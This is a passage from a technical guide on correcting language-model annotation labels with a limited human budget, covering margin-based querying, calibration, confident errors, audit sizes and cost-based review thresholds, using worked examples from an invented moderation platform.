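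They compared system rankings using *Kendall's tau*, the share of system pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. The table gives the 70B model's results on TREC-8 from the first version of the paper. The columns show what fraction of the 86,829 documents people judged.

| Method | 1/512 | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
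| Model alone | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Model with random queries | 0.788 | 0.789 | 0.797 | 0.832 | 0.898 |
| Model with smallest margins | 0.789 | 0.794 | 0.818 | 0.883 | 0.912 |
| LARA, one assessor per topic | 0.845 | 0.882 | 0.904 | 0.950 | 0.977 |
| Human-only pooling | 0.547 | 0.699 | 0.882 | 0.940 | 0.970 |
| Human-only active learning | 0.411 | 0.745 | 0.858 | 0.934 | 1.000 |

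At 1/64, people judged about 1,357 documents. Choosing them by margin raised tau by only 0.006 over the model alone, while LARA raised it by 0.094. Assuming no ties, LARA's ranking put about 94% of system pairs in the right order, compared with 89% for the model alone.

Much of LARA's advantage must come from relabelling. At 1/512, people judged only about 170 documents, far too few to correct many labels directly, yet tau rose from 0.788 to 0.845. The random and margin methods kept the model's original cut-off of 0.5. A fairer test of how LARA chooses queries would compare it with random queries followed by the same calibration. The paper doesn't include that comparison, so it remains unclear how much LARA's choice of documents adds to the correction.

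Other results in the revised paper are less favourable. On Robust04 at 1/64, the margin rule and LARA tied at 0.951. On TREC-COVID, the margin rule did worse than the model alone at small budgets. On TREC-8, changing the prompt raised the model's score from 0.788 to 0.871 without any human judgments, nearly as large a gain as LARA made with 1,357 judgments. A project team should therefore try several prompts before spending its budget on queries.

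Human-only methods catch up with LARA when the budget is large. *Pooling* means judging the documents that each search system ranked highest. In the revised paper, it scored 0.982 on TREC-8 with half the documents judged, compared with 0.977 for LARA. The human-only active learning method in the table, which looks for documents likely to be relevant, reproduced the full ranking at that budget. At small budgets, LARA did much better than either method, even with the 8B model.

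A high tau can hide serious mistakes about individual systems. One system on TREC-8 fell 99 places when only the model's labels were used. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (Otero and Parapar, 2026) describes an entry that ordered its results using a language model as a relevance judge. The entry came 5th when a language model supplied the judgments and 28th when people did.

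Otero and Parapar have people judge the top three documents from every system, choosing documents by importance rather than by the model's uncertainty. Llama 3.1 8B labels the rest, with some of the human judgments as examples in its prompt. Otero and Parapar measured how well the labels preserved conclusions about which systems differ significantly, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On two collections, the best version scored 0.93 and 0.88, compared with 0.73 and 0.76 for the human judgments alone. But on TREC-8, adding the model's labels lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.73.

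Errors near the top of a ranking do more harm than errors further down, but LARA's theorem doesn't account for this difference. A platform could do so by multiplying each comment's chance of error by the number of people likely to see it.

### Learning from examples that the rule selected

LARA's calibrator learns almost entirely from documents near the estimated crossing point. This non-random selection doesn't by itself bias the calibrator, because LARA chooses by score and so cannot favour wrongly labelled documents among those with the same score. At any given score, the share of relevant documents among those judged is therefore a fair estimate of the share among those not judged.

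*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) used simulations to show when selection causes bias. When selection depended only on observed information, the calibration curve stayed the same but became less precise in some bands than in others. When selection depended on the outcome itself, a perfectly calibrated model appeared miscalibrated. Weighting the selected cases recovered the true curve.

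Annotation projects can create this bias by choosing queries with a second signal. Suppose the platform has people judge only the comments on which two models disagree, and half of the disputed labels in its top band are wrong (an invented figure), compared with 2% in the whole band. A calibrator fitted to those judgments would correct a probability of 0.99 to about 0.5. The active sampling in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) carries the same risk, because it can pick texts using a learned predictor of annotation errors. Weighting each judgment by 1 divided by its inclusion probability corrects the bias, but only if every comment had some chance of selection.

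When selection depends only on the score, the remaining weakness is that the calibrator has to extrapolate. Suppose people judge 100 comments with scores between 0.85 and 0.95 in the invented example, where the true slope is 1. These judgments locate the crossing point well, but the standard error of the slope is about 0.6, so the data can barely distinguish a slope of 1 from one of 0.5. For 6,000 comments with a score of 0.01, a slope of 1 implies about 7 violations and a slope of 0.5 implies about 194. All 6,000 get the label "0" either way, but the uncertainty affects any forecast of how many errors remain.

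Spreading some queries across the scale makes the slope estimate more precise. If 20 of the 100 judgments were spaced evenly in log-odds between scores of 0.01 and 0.99, the standard error of the slope would fall to about 0.4, but about six fewer errors would be corrected.

Choosing the extra queries at random from the pool improves the slope less, because most of them are comments with very high or very low scores. But random queries can reveal that the curve has the wrong shape at those scores. If the platform replaced 100 of its 500 margin queries with random ones, it would correct about 166 errors instead of 200, and about 60 of its judgments would be in the top band. The random queries also serve as an audit sample, which is the main protection against confident errors.

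In *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025) estimate miscalibration by comparing each example's predicted probability with a weighted average of the human labels on examples with similar predictions. They query the examples with the largest gap first and break ties by choosing those with the lowest confidence. They prove that the weighted average approaches the true frequency as labels accumulate, even though the queries are not a random sample. With only a few hundred labels, though, some parts of the probability scale may have no labeled examples nearby.

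They tested the method on image classifiers retrained after each round. In one test, they distorted the confidence scores used by the ordinary least-confidence rule by a random factor for each image, and the resulting classifier was less accurate. Labels from such queries would not improve an annotator model with fixed weights, but they would improve its calibrator.

A project with more labels can keep calibration separate from querying. *Calibrating Large Language Model Probabilities to Achieve Target Recall* does this for screening medical papers. It fits an isotonic correction on 20% of an already labelled dataset, chooses the cut-off on another 20% and tests on the rest. This avoids relying on queried examples, but it uses labels that the platform would need to correct errors.

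### Batch size and near-duplicates

Refitting after every judgment suits one person working alone. Teams find batches easier, and Hakimi and colleagues queried 50 comments per round for ten rounds. The risk is that every query in a batch relies on the same estimates. If the platform sent 500 comments scored 0.50 in one batch, and only 10% of them broke the policy, most of the budget would go on comments that a simple correction could have labelled.

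A small first batch limits this waste. With 25 judgments at a score of 0.50, the platform would expect to find two or three violations. If the slope is 1, this places the crossing point between roughly 0.82 and 0.95, which is one standard error on either side of the estimate. Later batches can be larger because the estimates change less.

Duplicates waste judgments too, since copies of a comment get nearly the same score and reach the front of the queue together. A project should merge exact copies before it starts and give them all the same human label. *A Human-in-the-Loop Pipeline for Multi-Class SRL Classification* (Kissmehl, Viberg and colleagues, 2026) merged identical student messages and kept the human label when labels conflicted. If only model labels conflicted, it treated the message as unlabelled.

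Near-copies need more care, because one added "not" can reverse the correct label. The project can still postpone judging them. Judging 40 versions of one spam comment would also skew the calibration, because the calibrator would count them as 40 independent pieces of evidence.

*CAL-Log* (Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya, 2026) skips any text whose similarity to an already labelled text exceeds 0.95. In a test on four datasets, removing this filter increased the simulated judging time needed to train a good classifier from 32.9 to 38.9 minutes. Broader rules that spread queries over different kinds of text matter more for training a classifier than for correcting individual labels.

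### Unequal judging times

Long comments take more time to judge than short ones. If the budget is in hours, the platform should rank comments by their chance of error divided by judging time. Suppose one label has a 40% chance of being wrong and takes 20 seconds to check, while another has a 30% chance and takes 8 seconds (invented figures). Checking labels like the first corrects 1.2 errors per minute on average, and checking labels like the second corrects 2.25, so the platform should send the 8-second comment to a human first.

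CAL-Log applies this idea to classifier training. It divides the entropy of each text by a predicted judging time:

time = α + β × log(1 + length in tokens)

Here α is the fixed time needed to start a new text, and β controls how much time length adds. The logarithm assumes that people skim long texts. With the method's starting values of α = 5 and β = 3, a text of 500 tokens takes about 1.4 times as long to judge as one of 50. The program updates both values for each person using the last five judging times.

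In simulations, training a classifier to an F1 score of 0.80 took an average of 38 minutes of judging with CAL-Log, 94 with random choice and 149 with entropy alone. Much of the gap between CAL-Log and entropy comes from one dataset of film reviews, on which entropy took 538 minutes. The medians are 29 minutes for CAL-Log and 71 for entropy. The averages cover only the six of ten datasets on which any method reached 0.80, and the paper reports no statistically significant advantage for CAL-Log over entropy.

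The simulations also don't support the logarithm in particular. Simulated judging time was proportional to length, and a version of the method that used the same relationship reached 0.80 slightly sooner, in 32 minutes. The case for dividing by time is therefore stronger than the case for this formula. A project can time its first batch and fit its own formula.

### Several people, and their mistakes

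LARA's original loop would require every assessor to be available whenever one of their topics came up. Takehi and colleagues therefore divided the topics into groups, one per assessor, and gave each group an equal share of the budget. This barely changed the results. On TREC-8 at 1/64, tau was 0.870 with one assessor, 0.868 with three and 0.882 with a separate assessor for each topic. A platform can likewise give each staff member a separate queue. Because all staff apply the same policy, the platform should have them judge some of the same comments to check that they interpret the policy the same way.

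People also make more mistakes on hard comments, which uncertainty rules tend to select. Suppose the staff mislabel 20% of the 500 comments in the platform's least certain band. Judging them all would reduce the errors there from 200 to 100, rather than to zero. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026), a study of uncertainty sampling with simulated label noise, suggests repeated labelling or referral to an expert in such cases.

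If three people judged each comment and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong 10.4% of the time. But 500 judgments would then cover only 166 comments and remove about 49 errors, half as many as single judgments would. In this case, the platform should get one judgment per comment and refer the comments that the staff find difficult to an expert.

If people mislabel violations and non-violations at the same rate, their mistakes flatten the calibrator's curve but don't move the point where it crosses 50%. For example, if 20% of labels are wrong, a group of comments with 50% violations still appears to have 50%, but a group with 10% appears to have 26%.

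### When to stop

A project with a flexible budget can compare the cost of correcting another error with the harm the error would do. Suppose each judgment costs 10 cents. Correcting an error then costs the platform 25 cents in its least certain band, 50 cents in the next, $1.25 in the third and $5 in the top band. If each uncorrected error costs the platform $1, the platform should stop after the first 1,500 comments.

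The number of wrong labels found in each batch gives a running estimate of how much review each correction takes. Kissmehl and colleagues reviewed four batches of about 50 machine labels and found 42, 28, 24 and 26 wrong labels. They chose which labels to review by comparing each message with human-labelled messages, not by label probability. The share of wrong labels levelled off at about half, so more review would probably have kept finding errors. The classifier they trained on the labels improved less steadily. Its F1 score was 0.328 without any corrections and 0.320 after two batches and 70 corrections.

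Averaging several batches is safer than relying on one, because if 20% of the labels are wrong, a batch of 50 will usually contain between 5 and 15 errors. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* also recommends comparing uncertainty sampling with random sampling at every budget. Including a few randomly chosen comments in each batch allows a rough comparison. If the selected comments don't have a higher error rate than the random ones, the project should change the signal it uses to select them.

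The platform cannot use the batch yield to estimate how many errors are in the rest of the pool. After the 500 margin queries, the model's uncorrected probabilities imply that 355 wrong labels are left. The true number is 520, and the 165 additional errors are all on examples with a top-label probability of at least 0.90, where the margin rule made no queries.

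## Confident errors that are never queried

Of the platform's 720 wrong labels, 320 (44%) have a top-label probability of at least 0.90. The margin rule corrects none of them, because all 500 of its queries fall in the least certain band.

| Top-label probability | Comments | Wrong labels | Corrected by 500 margin queries | Still wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.90 | 1,500 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
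| 0.90 and above | 8,500 | 320 | 0 | 320 |

Confident errors make up 62% of the remaining errors. Tripling the budget to 1,500 judgments would not help, since that would only just cover the comments with label probabilities below 0.90.

Calibration error is a poor guide to how many confident labels are wrong. The model's ECE is only 0.017, but 3.8% of its 8,500 confident labels, or about 320, are wrong. Even if the model's probabilities were exactly right, about 155 of these labels would be wrong.

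### Why the queries do not reveal the problem

A second platform could have the same comments in each band, but with 1,200 errors in the top band instead of 120. Both platforms would query the 500 least certain comments and find 200 errors. A calibrator fitted to those judgments would make the same forecast for both top bands, although one has ten times as many errors.

Training a new model on the mixed labels does not help either. Suppose 200 comments use a hostile idiom and the annotator model labels them all "0" with a probability of 0.99. No person sees them, so a classifier trained on these labels learns to label the idiom harmless. If the platform then tests the classifier against other labels from the annotator model, this mistake is scored as correct.

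Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on model labels made a larger share of their errors with high confidence than classifiers trained on human labels. With human labels, 2–14% of a classifier's errors had a confidence above 0.90, depending on the base model. The range was 11–30% with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21–39% with labels from Qwen3.5. Part of the difference may come from the much larger number of model labels used in training. A review queue sorted by confidence would catch fewer of the errors made by classifiers trained on model labels.

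### Unknown unknowns

Machine learning researchers studied this problem before language models became annotators. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) call a model's low-confidence errors *known unknowns* and its high-confidence errors *unknown unknowns*, and argue that active learning finds only the known unknowns. They take the distinction from Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, who in 2015 had people search for a model's unknown unknowns.

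One example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly in the training data, so the classifier may learn to use colour alone. If it does, it will label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea of confident errors to models that predict which students will succeed, where such an error could leave a struggling student without help.

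Recent studies of language models measure confident errors in three ways that are easy to confuse. In the running example, 44% of errors are confident, 3.8% of confident labels are wrong, and 3.2% of all comments have a confident wrong label. The first figure is the share of errors that the margin rule will miss, and the second is the chance that an unchecked confident label is wrong.

The first two can rank models differently. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested the decision model Jev and several language models as judges of which of two answers is better. The tests used RewardBench, which contains ordinary preferences, and JudgeBench, which contains harder questions with objectively correct answers. A verdict counts as confident if its probability is at least 0.90.

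| Benchmark and judge | Share of errors that are confident | Error rate of confident verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|
| RewardBench, Jev | 21% | 2.1% |
| RewardBench, GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 3.5% |
| JudgeBench, Jev | 12% | 6.5% |
| JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 2.0% |

On JudgeBench, a larger share of GPT-6's errors were confident, but its confident verdicts were wrong less often because it made far fewer errors overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro was confident in 53% of its errors on RewardBench and 68% on JudgeBench, so sending only its uncertain verdicts to people would have missed those errors. GPT-6 and Gemini stated their probabilities, whereas Jev returns them directly.

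*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) uses the third measure. Wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10 made up 31.7% of all cases for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity AI and 6.7% for ChatGPT.

Averages can also hide large differences between groups. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found errors in 11% of the English answers that GPT-4o worded with certainty and 18% of the Mandarin ones. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of content moderation, Llama-3.1-8B had a pooled ECE of 0.368, but its ECE was 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on benign ones, which it often flagged by mistake. Sorting texts by their true class always creates some gap, because it groups all the errors of one kind together, but a gap this large means the model was usually sure when it wrongly flagged a benign text. A project doesn't know the true classes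 in advance, but it can compare error rates between the labels that the model assigned.

### Where confident errors come from

One cause is a guideline that the model consistently misreads. When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 a single question about each TikTok comment, it labelled comments about welfare as hostile 28.7 percentage points more often than people did. They then split the question in two, asking first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. The gap fell to 0.7 points. But for comments about border control, models applied the hostile label 45 to 63 points more often than people did in all four combinations of model and prompt. Hakimi and colleagues did not report the label probabilities, so these consistent errors may or may not have been confident.

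Sometimes the model follows the written guideline correctly, but the human coders also used unwritten rules. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes coding rules for statements by European politicians. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. Independent coders, who like a language model had only the published rules, reached about 0.43.

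In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), human raters gave essays one of the top two grades in 36.3% of cases, while Jev and three language models did so in at most 4.2%. Jev's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.49). Unwritten rules may also explain the difference in grades, though probably not fully, because Perplexity's Decider, a rival decision model, came close to the raters' accuracy in one of its modes with the same written criteria.

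A model can be confident even when the text it sees doesn't contain the answer. Li and colleagues had three models judge whether general answers contained false claims, without reference text to check them against. The models agreed with 53.5% to 56% of the human labels, where guessing would give 50%, but their average confidence was 0.91 to 0.96. A moderation platform has a similar problem if it shows the model a reply without the post it answers.

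Dialect can shift labels in one direction for a whole group of writers. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models the same messages in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Eighteen models were more likely to call the AAVE version toxic, and the average increase across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 were more likely to call it angry. The test used only 20 constructed pairs and did not measure confidence. Törnberg argues that comparing model labels with a small sample of human labels is unlikely to expose this bias. If 1% of a platform's comments were in the dialect, a random sample of 300 would contain about three of them.

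A text's style can mislead the model. Li and colleagues used pairs of answers that differ in how elaborate their writing is. Jev's confident verdicts were wrong 1.5% of the time when the better answer was the more elaborate one, and 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was. Most of those errors had a confidence below 0.99. Above that level, Jev was wrong on 5 of 354 pairs.

Models can also make confident errors on kinds of data that were not in their training set. Lakkaraju and colleagues found such errors when they applied classifiers trained on electronics reviews to book reviews. A language model is trained on a far wider range of text, but an ordinary word can acquire a hostile meaning after training ends. The model then interprets the word in its old sense with high confidence.

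Finally, the human label may be wrong rather than the model's. A member of Li and colleagues' team rechecked disputed answers in a factuality test without seeing the original labels or the models' verdicts. For 24 of 26 answers where both Jev and GPT-6 had disagreed with the label, the evidence did not support the label. Correcting the labels reduced GPT-6's error count on a set of 240 answers from 32 to 4.

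Human annotators often err by missing labels that apply. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) compared routine human annotations of speakers' attributes with an expert's corrections. For eight of nine labels, annotators were right more than 90% of the time when they assigned the label. But they often found only about half of the texts that deserved a given label. The compared texts were chosen mainly because the model and the annotators disagreed, so the annotators probably missed a smaller share across the whole collection.

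Rechecking only disagreements also makes the model look more accurate than it is. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 cases in which models and annotators differed, and found that many were annotator errors. It notes that annotators may also have been wrong in cases where the models agreed with them, and those cases would add to the models' errors.

### Queries wasted on comments that people read differently

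The opposite failure is to use queries on comments that are uncertain because people disagree about them. Suppose that 200 of the platform's 500 queries go to comments on which the staff would split 60 to 40, and that the model's label matches the majority 60% of the time. One person's judgment also matches the majority 60% of the time, so replacing the model's label with it does not improve accuracy on average, and 40% of the queries are wasted.

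Gruber and colleagues argue that choosing examples with the highest entropy is unsuitable for such tasks, because high entropy may correctly reflect a range of human opinion. They describe an alternative by Baumler and colleagues, which trains a model to predict how people will split on each example, then queries the examples where the entropy of the predicted split differs most from the entropy of the model's probabilities. The table shows this method applied to three invented comments.

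| Comment | Model's probabilities | Predicted split among people | Model's entropy (bits) | People's entropy (bits) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| D | 0.50, 0.50 | 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| E | 0.50, 0.50 | 95%, 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| F | 0.99, 0.01 | 50%, 50% | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The margin rule would treat D and E alike and leave F until last. The alternative would skip D, where another human label would resolve little, and put F first because the model assigns a confident label to a comment people disagree about. But it would miss many clear errors. For example, if the model gave "0" a probability of 0.99 and 95% of people chose "1", the difference in entropy would be only 0.21 bits. The method also needs several human labels per example to train the predictor.

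A check that requires fewer judgments is to have two people judge each of the first 50 queries, which adds 50 judgments. On comments where people split 60 to 40, two people agree 52% of the time. Where they split 95 to 5, two people agree about 90% of the time. Agreement near 50% suggests that the policy needs clearer wording or an "unclear" label. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) proposes a similar test, in which two new annotators label a small sample using the model's instructions and their systematic errors serve as a measure of how ambiguous the task is.

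Confident errors often occur on examples that human raters disagree about. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of several datasets. Of these errors, 72 were on examples with more than one rater, and the raters had disagreed in 62 of those cases. This is another reason to get a second opinion, as recommended earlier, when a person rejects a confident label.

### How many checks an audit needs

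An *audit sample* is drawn at random, so it can reveal errors that the probabilities hide. Here the platform draws it from the 8,500 confident labels. If a share *r* of these labels is wrong, the chance that *n* checks find no errors is:

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Setting this to 5% gives roughly 3 / *n* as the highest error rate still plausible after an audit that finds no errors. After 300 checks without an error, the platform can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. That still allows up to about 85 errors among the 8,500 labels.

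| Checks | Upper limit on the error rate if no errors are found | Chance of finding an error if the rate is 2% | Chance of finding an error if the rate is 0.2% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 24 | 11.7% | 38% | 5% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 70% | 11% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 95% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99.8% | 45% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The random audit in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, the clinical trial study described earlier, found no errors in 24 items. The researchers concluded that their labels were about as accurate as those of two people working independently, but finding no errors in so few items does not rule out an error rate of 11%.

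At an error rate of 2%, as in the platform's top band, 149 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But the band's probabilities imply an error rate of 0.5%, and at that rate 149 checks would still find at least one error 53% of the time, so a single error would not show that the band is overconfident. With 350 checks, the platform could treat five or more errors as evidence of overconfidence. It would find that many 83% of the time if the true rate were 2%, but only 3% of the time if it were 0.5%.

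Errors concentrated in a small group are much harder to detect. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong in a group that makes up 1% of the pool. That is 20 errors in 10,000 comments, or 0.2% overall. By the formula, the platform would need about 1,500 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one of them, or about 1,390 if no comment is drawn twice. Both figures are well beyond its budget, and even that many checks might not reveal the group, because they would also turn up about 100 other errors. If the platform already suspects the group, 14 random checks within it give the same 95% chance.

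An audit also leaves fewer judgments for correcting errors. If the platform uses 300 of its 500 judgments on confident labels and 200 on the smallest margins, it corrects about 91 errors instead of 200. It would probably find about 11 confident errors, which would give a 95% interval of roughly 175 to 550 for the number of such errors among the 8,500 labels. A smaller random share leaves more judgments for the smallest margins but finds fewer confident errors. The mix of 100 random and 400 margin queries described earlier would find only about three.

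### Choosing where to look

The platform can find more of the confident errors if it knows where they are likely to be. In an earlier example, 63 of the 120 errors in the top band were among just 300 "1" labels. The table shows what the platform would find by using 100 judgments in different places.

| Where 100 judgments go | Errors found | Confident errors found |
|---|---:|---:|
| The least certain comments | 40 | 0 |
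| Random comments from the whole pool | 7 | 3 |
| Random comments at 0.90 and above | 4 | 4 |
| "1" labels at 0.99 and above | 21 | 21 |

The platform can discover this by *stratifying* the audit, or drawing a separate random sample from each category. A simple random audit of 150 comments from the top band would include about eight "1" labels, one or two of them wrong. An audit of 75 comments with each label would find about 16 errors among the "1" labels and one among the "0" labels. Any estimate for the whole pool must weight the categories by their size.

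The platform can stratify by language, topic or dialect in the same way, if it can identify them. Checking 14 examples per group gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error in a group with a 20% error rate. If the error rate is 5%, the same chance requires 59 checks. Ten groups would therefore need 140 checks at the 20% rate or 590 at the 5% rate.

When the groups are unknown, the platform can search for clusters of errors. The method that Lakkaraju and colleagues propose works as follows:

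1. Take the examples to which the model confidently gave one particular label.
2. Group them by content and confidence.
3. Have a person judge one example from each group.
4. Give each group a score that combines the share of errors found so far with a bonus for having few judgments.
5. Judge a random example from the group with the highest score, update the scores and repeat.

In a standard version of the rule, the bonus is √(2 ln *n* / *n*<sub>g</sub>), where *n* is the total number of judgments and *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number in the group. Their version also adjusts for each group shrinking as people judge its examples.

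On the dog and cat pictures, the method found confident errors more efficiently than choosing pictures at random or choosing those the classifier was least certain about. The search repeatedly selected white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and selected few white cats, which the classifier had seen in training. But in three of the four datasets, the researchers had created the errors by removing whole groups from the training data, so the errors were almost certain to form clusters. They also counted any confidence above 0.65 as high.

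Their budget was 20% of the confident examples, which would be 1,700 judgments for the platform. With a small budget, the bonus is much larger than the differences in error rate between groups. If the platform spread 200 judgments evenly over 20 groups, each group's bonus would be about 1.03, while error rates of 0% and 20% differ by 0.20. The rule would therefore keep sampling the groups almost equally. A simpler plan is to judge 14 comments from each of the 20 groups, or 280 in total.

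Grouping examples by topic can show where language model labels differ from human ones. Hakimi and colleagues sorted their comments into 22 topics and found that agreement between people and the two main models ranged from 37% to 96% across topics. However, they had 5,000 comments with human labels, and some topics were small.

Different models often make the same mistakes, even when they work in different ways. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on its most confident errors, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with a stronger second model, GPT-6. On 2,332 examples where Jev's confidence was 1, the two models were both right or both wrong in all but two cases. In some of the cases where both were marked wrong,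 the reference label was probably incorrect.

Disagreement with a model can still help people find errors in existing human labels. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used language models to decide when people should recheck a sentence's translation into formal logic. This saved effort because the models rarely flagged correct translations as wrong. The paper recommends checking on a small sample that this holds before using the method with other data or models.

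Another option is to pay people to find failures, with a larger reward when the model was more confident. People can use knowledge that the model lacks, such as new slang or a local insult. If each judgment cost 10 cents, finding one confident error by random checks would cost the platform about $2.66, so a smaller reward would be cheaper, before the cost of confirming each report. The reports would not show how common the errors are, because people look where they expect to find them. Lakkaraju and colleagues also object that this approach leaves the whole search to people.

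### Finding the cause of an error

A confident error is worth investigating because the same cause may have produced many others. Tai and Li suggest reviewing five examples of each error pattern, and up to ten if the cause remains unclear. The reviewer compares the text, the written rule, the human label and the model's label, then chooses one of four explanations:

- The rule clearly supports the human label, so the model made an error.
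- The rule clearly supports the model's label, or similar texts have different human labels, so the human labels need checking.
- The rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and clearer wording would fix it.
- The case needs a new decision about what the category should include.

They rewrite a rule only if the same problem appears in most of the examples reviewed. They also replace the category names with codes such as "L001" and run the model again. If accuracy changes, the model was relying on the category names as well as the definitions.

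Tai and Li tested their method on rules for classifying political violence in Pakistan and on the rules for politicians' statements. In both cases, the revised rules reduced the targeted errors in texts set aside for testing. These test sets contained 1,045 and 321 labelled texts, so a full evaluation may exceed the platform's entire budget, but reviewing five to ten examples does not. Some revisions worked with both Llama and Gemma, while the effects of others depended on the model.

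## Deciding when the model's label may stand

When people cannot judge every example, a project needs a rule for which of the model's labels to accept. The usual rule is to accept labels with confidence at or above a threshold and have people judge the rest. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a production moderation system that works this way. When the model's confidence is below the threshold, one person also labels the video. If that person disagrees with the model, a second person labels it, and the majority label is used.

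### A cut from costs

Let *q* be the chance that a label is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong label and *c* the cost of a review. Accepting the label costs *qL* on average and reviewing it costs *c*, so a review pays for itself when:

*q* × *L* > *c*, or *q* > *c* / *L*

If a review costs 10 cents and a wrong label costs $1, the platform should accept labels with at least a 0.90 chance of being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold, 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the cost of a wrong label, has the lowest expected cost if the probabilities are calibrated.

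Overconfidence lowers the cut in practice. If every probability is 0.05 too high, a nominal cut of 0.90 lets through labels with only a 0.85 chance of being right. Accepting a label whose true probability is *x* below the correct cut costs an extra *xL* on average. Suppose there are 50 comments for each percentage point below the cut. A bias of 0.05 then lets through 250 comments that people should have reviewed, at an average extra cost of 2.5 cents each, or $6.25. A bias of 0.10 lets through 500 at 5 cents each, or $25. Doubling the bias quadruples the loss, so a small uniform bias does little harm, but a large bias on one kind of text can be expensive.

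DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found biases of the second sort. They inferred eight models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often the models handed decisions to a person. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but the gap ranged from −38 points on some loan applications to +27 points on some Wikipedia comments that it judged for toxicity. The models also differed in when they handed over cases. GPT-5-mini handed over half of them when its accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano handed over half when its accuracy was about 91%. A project should therefore apply the cut in its own software instead of asking the model whether a person should look.

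A project with enough human labels can do without calibrated probabilities by choosing the cutoff with the lowest cost on a held-out labelled set, as Bachar and colleagues did.

If reviewers make mistakes at rate *r*, a review costs *c* + *rL* on average, so it is worthwhile only when *q* > *r* + *c*/*L*. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a rule of this form. If the platform's staff were wrong 5% of the time, the cutoff for accepting the model's label would fall from 0.90 to 0.85.

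The cutoff for review also changes if one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose a missed violation costs $5 and the removal of a harmless comment costs 50 cents (invented figures). If a comment has probability *P* of breaking the policy, labeling it "0" (harmless) costs 5*P* dollars on average, and labeling it "1" (violation) costs 0.5(1 − *P*) dollars. A 10-cent review is worthwhile only if both costs exceed 10 cents, so *P* must lie between 0.02 and 0.80.

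### A cut from an error target

Many projects can't estimate the cost of an error, so they limit the share of wrong labels instead. The platform's model makes 720 errors in 10,000 comments. A 5% limit allows 500, so reviewers have to correct 220. They would find 200 errors in the 500 least certain comments and the other 20 in about 100 reviews from the next band, for a total of about 600 reviews.

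The next table compares this with what happens if the platform trusts the model's probabilities, which imply only 555 errors in the pool.

| Target | Reviews needed | Reviews if the platform trusts the probabilities | Error rate it would then reach |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 600 | 138 | 6.7% |
| 3% | 1,750 | 775 | 4.7% |
| 1% | 5,000 | 2,600 | 2.3% |

The platform would miss all three targets, and by the largest factor at 1%, where the result depends most on confident labels.

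A "5% error rate" can also mean different things, and methods that promise one differ in which they use.

| What must stay at or below 5% | Reviews needed |
|---|---:|
| Wrong labels as a share of the whole finished dataset | 600 |
| Wrong labels as a share of the model labels that stand | 800 |
| Errors that nobody reviews, as a share of all the model's errors | 8,200 |

The first limit is the easiest to meet because the reviewed comments count as correct, which lowers the overall error rate. If people reviewed half of a dataset, a 5% limit on the overall error rate would allow a 10% error rate among the model labels that stand.

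### Putting an upper bound on the remaining errors

All these review counts assume that the platform knows its true error rates. In practice it has to estimate them from a sample, and the estimate may be too low. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, the method of Candès and colleagues, adds a margin for this:

1. Draw a random calibration sample from the pool and have people label it.
2. For each possible cut, count the wrong labels in the sample that would stand, and divide by the size of the whole sample.
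3. Add a margin to get an upper confidence bound on the error rate at that cut.
4. Start with the strictest cut and loosen it for as long as the bound stays within the target.
5. Have people judge everything below the final cut.

For a calibration sample of *m* items with an estimated error rate *e*, a simple 95% bound is:

*e* + 1.645 × √(*e*(1 − *e*) / *m*)

The table applies it to a sample of 500 of the platform's comments, assuming that the sample matches the true error rates exactly.

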